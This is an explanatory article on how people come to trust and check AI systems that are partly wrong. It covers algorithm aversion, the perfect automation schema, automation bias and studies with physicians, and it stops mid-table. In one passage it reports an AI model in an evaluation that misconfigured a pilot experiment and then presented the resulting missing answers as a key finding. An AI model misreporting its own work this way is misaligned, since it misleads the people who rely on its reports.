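# How expectations of machine reliability shape trust in AI systems that are partly wrong

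## What partial failure is and what it means to trust a system correctly

Researchers who study trust in automation examine when people rely on machines and whether they do so when they should. The field developed around autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, where people relied on machines too much in some cases and too little in others. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still build on, gives examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

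Chatbots and other AI systems have made this old problem harder. Most people learned what to expect from machines by using calculators, databases and spreadsheets, which return the same output for the same input and usually make it obvious when they break. A chatbot's answer can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, and the tenth reads just like the rest. Researchers disagree about what happens when people apply the older expectation to these systems. Some expect people to abandon a machine once they see it make a mistake. Others expect people to trust it by default and stop checking, and a third group thinks the main problem is that people trust it on the wrong tasks. Telling these views apart takes some vocabulary, because people treat several of the ideas as one in ordinary speech.

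### The same answer and the right answer

A deterministic tool always gives the same output for the same input. A pocket calculator gives 391 for 17 × 23 every time. A probabilistic system produces estimates, each with some probability of being right, and that probability varies from task to task. For example, if a weather forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that one day shows almost nothing about the forecaster. To judge the forecaster, you would have to look at many days with a 30% forecast and see whether it rained on about 30% of them.

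A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, even if that output is wrong. Suppose an accounting program should calculate sales tax on each invoice's total, but a programming mistake makes it round the tax down to a whole penny on every line. It loses about half a penny a line, so for a shop that bills 10,000 lines a month, the month's tax is about £50 too low. If the bookkeeper gets suspicious and runs the month again, the program will produce the same wrong figure. A bookkeeper who treats this as confirmation will become more confident without having any new evidence that the figure is right. Such faults can do far more harm, as when false shortfalls in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, helped to convict innocent branch managers.

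The two terms are not strict opposites, either. A forecasting program may be deterministic, always producing the same "30%" from the same measurements, but the 30% is still an estimate. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually write by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. An operator can switch off the random draw, which mostly stops the answers from varying but does not make them true. It is easy to forget that repeatability and correctness are separate, because calculators provide both.

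A partial failure is an output that is partly usable and partly wrong, usually with no sign of which part is wrong. Suppose a tenant asks an AI system to summarise a twelve-page lease and gets ten sentences back. Nine are accurate, but one gives the notice period as two months instead of three. If the tenant knew which sentence was wrong, the summary would be nearly as good as a perfect one. Without that knowledge, the tenant can either check all ten sentences against the lease, which uses up much of the time the summary saved, or rely on the summary without checking it.

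### Four properties of an error

Errors differ in size, visibility, predictability and whether they recur on a retry. Size distinguishes AI systems from older tools the least, since either a slip in a spreadsheet formula or a false sentence in a summary can cost a company pennies or millions. But the size of an AI error has little to do with how bad the text looks, which surprises people. A wrong notice period, for example, is only one word long.

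Visibility is a clearer difference, though people tend to exaggerate it. Older tools often fail with a crash, a blank screen or an error message, but they can also fail silently, as the rounding program did and as the ship's navigation system did in effect. Language models normally fail silently. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about "hallucinations", or plausible but false output from a language model. Of the 187 who used such systems, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% could not tell. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." The 18% could sensibly have given the same answer. Among the people who had spotted hallucinations, more than half said they recognized them by the poor quality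 of the content, so the survey largely counted errors that were noticeable and could not count those that respondents missed.

How visible a failure is also depends on who is looking. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick reports that cross-checks found no major errors. But the first version was dull, which anyone could see, and it interpreted the poems confidently without accounting for what Auden had said about them, which only someone who knew Auden's criticism would catch. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick asked, but flagged none of them on its own. Mollick argues more broadly that the gaps in the best models have moved from simple errors towards taste and judgment. If so, the remaining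 failures are harder to see than a wrong date, and it is sometimes unclear whether they are failures or just the result of a vague request.

Errors are predictable when we can say beforehand where they will occur. The rounding fault affects every invoice of a certain form, so a programmer who finds it can list every affected account. AI errors can be predicted only roughly. When the research group Epoch AI tried out models on its own staff's work, the best ones did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, such as designing an experiment (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Knowing this helps a little, but users still cannot predict which of two similar questions about the same lease a system will get wrong. There is a formal theory of this unevenness between tasks that look alike.

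A deterministic tool repeats its error exactly, so running it again is useless as a check but very useful for finding the cause. Large software systems also have intermittent faults, which depend on timing or a dropped connection, and engineers hate them because they are hard to reproduce. With AI systems, a retry may or may not bring the error back. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a 2026 post by Toloka, a company that sells evaluations and training data, describes a test in which each model ran every business task five times. The models had to look up a policy, operate company software and leave the records in the right state. Fable 5, then the newest model, got all five runs right on 57.8% of the tasks.

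Two different systems could produce that number. One has about a 90% chance of success on any run of any task, since 0.9 to the fifth power is about 0.59. The other always succeeds on 57.8% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Running a task twice and comparing the results is an easy and decent check on the first system, but it is worthless for the second because the two wrong answers will agree. Real systems presumably lie between these two, so disagreement between runs is a good reason to look closer, while agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

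### Work that is 65% right

People used to deterministic tools tend to sort results into working and broken. Some tests of AI do the same. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which counts a freelance project as automated only if human evaluators rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Epoch AI has instead been grading by degree. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help.

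The graders scored the results against rubrics, which list the items Epoch would assess in an employee's work. The two top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automating the job, because the models may have picked up the easier items. They also consider a score of 65% "still a failed task", since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a human had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two in Epoch's index of benchmark results.

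A case from the October round illustrates what the missing 35% can include. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it capped the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do, although, as Hong and colleagues point out, they resulted from a flaw in the set-up. The experiment would have looked competently run to someone who read only the write-up, but its striking result was false.

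A pass mark suits someone who wants to hand a job over and never look at it again. A score by degree is more useful to someone who is ready to repair the work, but only if that person can find what needs repair, and an average score doesn't help with that. Some tasks do reach the pass mark. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping the task still involved a judgment that success most of the time is reliable enough for charts.

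### What it means to trust a system correctly

A mental model is a user's working beliefs about what a system can do, when it fails and how a failure will look. The tenant who assumes that a faulty summary would be garbled has an inaccurate mental model. Trust is the user's expectation that the system will perform well when its errors could affect them, so nobody needs to trust a summary they will never act on. Reliance is acting on an output, with or without checking it.

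Lee and See put these in a sequence taken from social psychology. Beliefs shape an attitude, which is trust, and trust shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour, which is reliance. Other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Someone with a deadline in ten minutes may use a summary they don't much believe. So an experimenter who measures only what people do has not measured what they expect.

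People also confuse trust with reliance when they describe themselves. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," wrote one respondent in Ryser and colleagues' study, who put the figure at 70–80% for information that has to be correct. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because an answer does not become less accurate when more depends on it. The remark is reasonable as a description of reliance, because how much a person checks should change with the stakes.

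Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that shape people's beliefs about a machine: its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Anyone can find out all three about a thermostat. Knowing how a language model works doesn't help most users, because no one can work out from the fact that it predicts the next fragment of text that it will get the notice period wrong and the deposit right. Users therefore rely heavily on performance, meaning the few answers they happen to have seen and checked. According to the research that Lee and See review, trust based on only one kind of information can be volatile.

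Their account of appropriate trust has three requirements. The first is calibration: the level of trust should match what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which leads to what they call misuse, or overreliance in more recent terms. Trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse, or underreliance. The second requirement is resolution: trust should respond to differences in capability. Resolution is poor if a large difference between two systems, or two tasks, makes only a small difference to a person's trust. The third is specificity: trust should be tied to particular functions rather than the whole system, and to particular times and situations. Time matters with AI because a provider can replace the model behind a product overnight, and a person's experience from last month is then with a different system.

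### What it is worth to know where the errors are

A worked example shows why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time overall, with 99% accuracy on the 80% of tasks that are routine and 79% on the 20% that are harder. In 1,000 tasks, it will make 8 errors on the 800 routine ones and 42 on the 200 harder ones. Each missed error is a loss of 100 units, while each check is a loss of 3 units and finds any error.

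| What the user checks | Checks per 1,000 tasks | Errors missed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Only the harder tasks | 200 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 200 tasks at random | 200 | 40 | 4.6 |
| Only the routine tasks | 800 | 42 | 6.6 |

Suppose an error loses the user 100 units and a check that prevents it uses 3. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 3%. A user who believes the assistant is right 98% of the time on every task expects to lose only 2 units per task without checking, and so never checks. The assistant is actually right 95% of the time, so the user loses an average of 5 units per task. This is a failure of calibration, caused by overestimating the assistant's accuracy by only three percentage points.

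A user who instead believes the system is 95% accurate is perfectly calibrated on average, and rightly decides that a 5% risk justifies a check. But without knowing where the errors are, this user has to check everything, at a cost of 3. Knowing something about the difference between the two kinds of task may not help either. A user who believes accuracy is 96% on routine tasks and 91% on harder ones still has the right average and knows which kind is worse. But both beliefs imply an error rate above 3%, so this user also checks everything, at the same cost. This user has poor resolution, believing the gap in accuracy is five points when it is really twenty. Only a user who believes accuracy is above 97% on routine tasks and below 97% on harder ones will check the harder ones alone, which reduces the cost to 1.4.

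The two rows with 200 checks differ only in which tasks are checked, and the cost falls from 4.6 to 1.4 entirely because the checker knows where the errors are. Checking only the routine tasks, which someone might do because they are quicker to verify, is worse than checking nothing.

The assumption that a check finds every error is generous. If checks catch only four errors in five, checking everything costs 4 per task and checking only the harder tasks costs 2.24, so the order stays the same. The result depends more on how well the user can tell the two kinds of task apart. Suppose checks do find every error, but only half of the 200 tasks the user picks out as hard are hard. The cost of selective checking rises to 3.4, and checking everything would be cheaper. On these numbers, a user who checks 200 tasks has to find more than 60% of the harder ones for selective checking to cost less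 than checking everything, which is difficult when the hard tasks look like the easy ones.

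## The view that people expect machines to be perfect and punish their errors

According to one long-standing view in psychology, people expect machines to work almost perfectly, so a visible error surprises them, stays in their memory and convinces them that the machine is broken. Psychologists call this belief the perfect automation schema. A schema is a set of expectations that people bring to anything of a certain type. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, and her colleagues developed the idea in the early 2000s while studying why people use automated aids too little or too much.

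Holders of this view think that trust in a machine starts high, then falls further after a mistake than trust in a person who makes the same one. They do not think that people dislike machines. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes the difference to how people explain errors. They blame a person's mistake on circumstances but take an algorithm's mistake as a sign that the whole system is inadequate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a stronger finding by Renier and colleagues, that people lose trust in algorithms faster whatever the context or severity of the error. If that is right, the tenant who finds a wrong notice period in the lease summary will also disregard the nine accurate sentences, and perhaps stop using the system.

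High initial trust is easy to recognise in early chatbot users. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* illustrates the schema with ChatGPT, whose answers many early users trusted before they learned that it sometimes invented references. They may also have trusted it because quick answers were so useful to them. It is harder to establish that trust falls steeply after an error, and most of the experiments address this.

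### Spotting soldiers and drawing diagrams

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

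That exception fits the schema well, since an error explained in advance is no longer a surprise. But the explanation also raised trust when the aid did not deserve it. TU Dortmund describes a more recent experiment with 261 people in which apologies and explanations after a chatbot's failure restored trust about equally, but more people kept using the chatbot after an explanation. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) gave 218 people an AI system's ratings of six job applicants, three of which were 40% too low. Participants who also got reasons for the ratings followed the wrong ones more closely. Explanations can apparently make people more tolerant of errors without helping them find errors.

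If errors reduce trust because they surprise people, more surprising errors should reduce it more. A 2006 experiment tested this with another target-detection task, in which the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. People whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, which made their overall performance worse. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that missed obvious targets was unlikely to find the ones they couldn't see themselves.

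In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use generative AI less after seeing it fail at easy tasks than after seeing it fail at hard ones. They expected this result, citing two earlier findings that people judge a predictive model less accurate when it errs on an easy task. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong, with the errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, against 25 cents for those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI somewhat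 more than errors on hard ones did, so the effect may exist but be too weak to change what people will pay.

Average bids fell surprisingly little as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. A bidder who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. If the tool's record carried over to the new task, those bids would be 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so, which would lower every bid. Still, trust seems to have started low and reacted weakly to errors, almost the reverse of what the schema predicts.

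### Abandoning the better forecaster

The best-known evidence for the view comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer. Participants used data such as test scores, work experience and interview quality to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

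Before the main task, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets, and a fourth saw none. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, with a cash bonus depending on the results. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. This tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative, is called algorithm aversion.

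The result held in a further study where participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. It also held in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, that asked participants to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. Human forecasts in those two studies had nearly twice the model's error. Across all the studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and human forecasts perform saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study that difference could have been chance.

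Confidence in the model also fell more than people's confidence in themselves. In the admissions study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had watched it make forecasts rated it at 2.49. People's confidence in their own forecasts fell only from 2.70 to 2.47 after they had seen themselves make errors, even though those errors were larger than the model's. This smaller drop could be due to chance.

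"Abandon" is a strong word for some of these effects, though. In Dietvorst and colleagues' larger airline study, among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, a majority (55%) of those who had seen it make mistakes still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

It is also unclear whether an expectation of perfection explains the aversion. Participants in the smaller airline study who had watched the model said on average that it had performed about as well as they expected, which would be odd if its errors had shocked them. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare people and models, they rated people as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They may therefore have seen human errors as temporary and the model's as permanent. If so, they were right about the model, which was a fixed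 formula, but too optimistic about themselves. In a study where all 206 participants made practice forecasts with feedback, their average error was 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This result also suggests that the schema isn't the only cause of the aversion, since someone who thought that one error proved a machine broken would have little reason to use it again just because they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

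### High expectations and all-or-none thinking

If some people hold the schema more strongly than others, a questionnaire that measures it should predict who will lose trust after an error. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) wrote one in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. One part measures high expectations, or how well a person thinks automation performs, and the other measures all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. In two studies, participants answered the questions, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust.

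High expectations and all-or-none thinking turned out to be largely unrelated, and only all-or-none thinking was associated with a loss of trust after the aid erred. Merritt and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking may be the real schema and that high expectations are a separate matter. These results fit poorly with the usual version of the view, in which people punish errors because they expected so much.

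Later researchers ran two studies with a simulated robot and one with F-16 pilots, whose aircraft had an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. In all three, people with higher expectations of automation trusted the machine more, but all-or-none thinking was not linked to trust in this way. Together with the 2015 result, this suggests that expectations influence people's initial trust and that all-or-none thinking influences how much of it they lose.

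However, *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (2022) reports that the 2015 questionnaire had poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to questions about the same belief did not agree well with one another. A noisy scale can hide a real link, so the failure of high expectations to predict lost trust is weaker evidence against such a link. The updated scale is less useful for explaining why people don't forgive machines, because it counts low forgiveness after a failure as part of the schema.

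### Trust in AI that starts below trust in an expert

The most serious challenge to the schema is *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), which tested it and found something close to its opposite. Participants worked on a simulated medical X-ray task with advice they were told came from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included failures, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the AI less than the expert but more than the novice. Their trust in the AI fell after the failures and later recovered, and the study found no difference in how far people forgave the three advisers.

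The findings in *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, count against both parts of this view. People trusted the AI less than human experts throughout, so it did not start with near-perfect trust. Trust fell after a failure and slowly recovered in the same way for both, so people did not judge the AI's errors more harshly. The researchers call this pattern an imperfect automation schema.

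Members of the same Berlin group had already found much of this in three earlier experiments with a total of 823 participants. The tasks were loan decisions, X-ray images and a simulated chemical plant. Participants made ten decisions with advice, and for half of the participants the seventh piece of advice was obviously wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, they trusted an experienced human colleague more than the AI, by 8 points for loans, 17 for X-rays and 12 for the plant. They also underestimated how reliable the advice was. In the loan task they put its reliability at about 85% when it was 90% or 100%, whether the adviser was a machine or a person. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that the schema may be why people underestimate imperfect automation, but that cannot be the whole explanation if they underestimate experienced colleagues too.

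One good reply from defenders of the schema is that the result depends on which person the machine is compared with. In the forecasting studies the human alternative was an amateur, either the participant or another participant, and Rieger and colleagues also found that people trusted the AI more than a novice. The label "expert" can affect how people respond even to a machine. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) describes research in which calling an automated aid an expert changed how readily people confirmed targets that it had falsely identified. An experiment that compares an AI with a human expert may therefore partly measure the effect of that word. But this reply supports only the schema's claim that trust in machines starts high. It does not explain why people forgave the AI's failures as readily as the novice's.

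Another reply is that participants may not have believed the cover story that a person was behind the advice, which came from a computer program whatever its label. In the three earlier experiments, everyone also read that their support was more than 90% reliable. This implied that it would sometimes be wrong, so they had little reason to be shocked by an error. The experimenters then left out participants who had exactly followed the obviously wrong advice, because they could not tell trust from inattention. This was sensible, but it removed some of the people who may have trusted the machine most.

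The task and the people doing it may also matter. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated diagnostic advice more highly when it was labeled as coming from an AI than from a human radiologist, the reverse of the Berlin result for X-rays. All the advice in that study was correct, so the result concerns initial trust and cannot show how physicians react to an error.

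In the Berlin group's three earlier experiments, the AI already started behind, and the group collected that data between November 2020 and April 2021, well before ChatGPT came out. Those dates do not fit the argument, which defenders might make, that the schema was once common and faded as the public got used to chatbots that make mistakes. Anthis and colleagues did find a hint of such fading in an exploratory analysis, where errors on easy tasks seemed to matter more to people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

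Other recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person but agreed with both equally often. If this is aversion, it is mild, since it slowed decisions without changing them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the American public with a sample from the military academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice from a decision aid about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study counts every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, but people can also reject it because they are sure of their own answer. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, a small 2025 experiment, trust fell while the robot worked without error and rose after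 it had failed, which neither side would have predicted. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people followed AI advisers more often than human ones. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a survey of this literature, describes resistance to AI advice as "neither universal nor stable", which seems fair.

There is better support for the idea that surprise drives the loss of trust. When Hunsicker and colleagues asked participants how far the AI's ratings of job applicants had violated their expectations, the answers statistically accounted for the whole effect of the inaccurate ratings on trust. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show that people are harder on machines. We would also hope for this result, since a rating that is 40% too low should violate expectations and reduce trust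 somewhat.

### When one error is good evidence

It can be rational to trust a system less after it makes an error. How much less depends on how much more likely a faulty system is than a sound one to make that error. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a new system is sound, and believes that a sound system gets 1% of easy tasks wrong while a faulty one gets 20% wrong. Because a faulty system is 20 times as likely to get an easy task wrong, one such error should lower the odds that the system is sound from 9:1 to 9:20, leaving the user only 31% sure. If a sound system gets 20% of hard tasks wrong and a faulty one gets 40% wrong, one error on a hard task should lower the odds only to 9:2, leaving the user 82% sure.

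The same arithmetic may explain why all-or-none thinking predicted lost trust when high expectations did not. A user who starts out 99% sure that the system is sound, and accepts that sound systems sometimes err, should still be 83% sure after an error on an easy task, so high expectations limit the loss of trust. An all-or-none thinker believes that a sound machine never errs, so a single error reduces confidence to zero, however high it was before. This rule works for a pocket calculator, because one that gives 392 for 17 × 23 is faulty. It doesn't work for a system that produces estimates, which will make some errors even when it is working properly.

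It was therefore reasonable for people to distrust an aid on difficult trials after it had missed easy targets. A human lookout who missed obvious targets would probably miss hidden ones too. The participants were wrong about this aid because the experimenters had decided where it would fail, but the participants couldn't have known that.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in the forecasting studies how accurate they thought each forecaster was, so we can check whether people overreacted. The table compares people who had seen no forecasts with people who had seen both the model's and their own. The first two rows come from the admissions study and the others from the larger airline study. The true hit rates in the admissions study follow from the average bonuses, since participants earned a dollar for each hit and had ten chances.

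| What participants estimated | Saw no forecasts | Saw both forecasters | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Own forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 32% | 14% |
| States the model ranks exactly right, of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States they rank exactly right, of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
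| Own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People expected far too much of the model, as the schema predicts, but they also expected far too much of themselves. Without having seen any forecasts, they overestimated the number of states the model would rank exactly right by a factor of five, and their own number by a factor of more than seven. Seeing both forecasters perform roughly halved the two estimates and brought them closer to the truth. On these measures, people were right to lose faith in the model and should have lost more. Experience misled them only about the average error, where they came away thinking the model was worse than it was.

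People who had seen both forecasters still rated the model above themselves on every measure in the table, so it was irrational for them to be less likely to bet on it than people who had seen neither. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for these estimates after the choice, so some participants may have adjusted them to justify their choice. But people who had bet on themselves would then have raised their estimates of their own forecasts, and the model was still rated higher.

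## The view that people trust machines by default and stop checking

In the experiments where people turned against a machine, its mistakes were usually easy to see. Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, told participants the true result after each forecast. People rarely get such prompt feedback outside the laboratory. The tenant with the faulty lease summary may not learn that the notice period is wrong until the landlord objects months later.

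A second view is that people learn from dependable tools that checking is a waste of time, and then carry the habit of not checking over to systems that do need to be checked. Few people, for example, repeat a calculator's multiplication by hand. A chatbot that gets one sentence in ten wrong does little to change this habit, because its users mostly don't notice the errors.

Both views hold that people start out expecting a lot from machines, and someone who takes the second view can accept that a glaring error would destroy trust. The two views differ on how often people notice errors, and therefore on whether the bigger danger is rejecting a useful system or following a wrong answer.

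Psychologists and engineers developed this view for cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described the misuse of automation as overreliance that can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. They listed workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. The inclusion of reliability suggests that improving a machine can make people worse at catching the errors that remain.

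### How a run of right answers reduces checking

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and a new user checks every answer. There is a 60% chance that the first ten answers are all correct, in which case checking starts to look pointless and the user cuts down to one answer in five. Over the next 100 answers, the assistant makes about five errors and the user finds about one. If the user assumes the unchecked answers were correct, the assistant now seems 99% accurate. The user then cuts down to one answer in twenty and finds about one error in every 400 answers, although the assistant still makes about 20.

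This user mistakenly counts unchecked answers as right. A more careful user would divide the errors found by the number of answers checked, which would still give an error rate of about 5% on average. But even the careful user has a 36% chance of finding no errors in twenty checks, so a small number of checks provides little evidence.

The decline in checking continues only while the errors are hard to see. An obvious error would interrupt it, and the user would presumably go back to checking more.

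People can also stop checking without having decided that the machine is safe. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains poor monitoring, usually called automation complacency, largely in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Warning an overworked nurse that the software makes mistakes will not give the nurse more time to look for them.

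The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook something the machine didn't mention (an error of omission). A tenant makes an error of commission by giving two months' notice because the summary gives the wrong notice period. If the summary leaves out a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent, and the tenant never looks for one, that is an error of omission. Checking each sentence of the summary against the lease would catch the wrong notice period but not the missing clause, because no sentence in the summary mentions it.

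### Advice with an algorithm's name on it

If people trust machines by default, they should give the same advice more weight when they think it came from a machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested this in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and was a pound too low. Some people read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people.

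Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their first guess towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses 183 pounds, is advised 163 and then guesses 173 has moved 50% of the way. On average, people moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The results were similar when 215 people predicted songs' positions in the charts (37% and 21%) and when 286 people predicted how someone would rate a potential date (38% and 26%).

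The researchers call this preference algorithm appreciation, and others in their field did not expect it. They offered 119 academics a chance at a bonus for predicting the dating result. On average, the academics expected people to give the algorithm's advice 14 percentage points less weight than human advice.

Algorithm appreciation conflicts with algorithm aversion less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than they chose a person. The participants who guessed weights and dates had not seen the algorithm make mistakes either.

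Algorithm appreciation is also different from overreliance. Someone who receives advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move about halfway towards it to be as accurate as possible. The advice in this case was the average of 415 guesses, which deserves more weight, so even the people who thought it came from an algorithm moved too little. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

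Logg and colleagues also collected 226 definitions of an algorithm, most of which described a calculation or a step-by-step procedure. One person wrote that an algorithm should "yield the same result for the same input exactly and consistently". A calculator does this, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. It would take a further experiment to show that people who think of algorithms this way also check them less.

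### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more direct test, a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate and clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the chatbot.

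Because the other group had good advice, the difference in scores combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of useful ones. Separating the two requires knowing how well doctors perform without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline, incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below it.

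A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that doctors can catch more of these errors when nudged to check. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, at 1.4 to 13.9 points. The result fits the idea that inattention was the problem, since the ratings didn't teach the doctors any medicine. But the ratings also served as a second opinion, and the doctors may simply have deferred to it.

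Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied both doctors and the public. In the public experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a mole. An AI system's predictions were right for ten and wrong for two. Everyone saw the predictions, but what was shown with them varied. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points.

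| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the relevant areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

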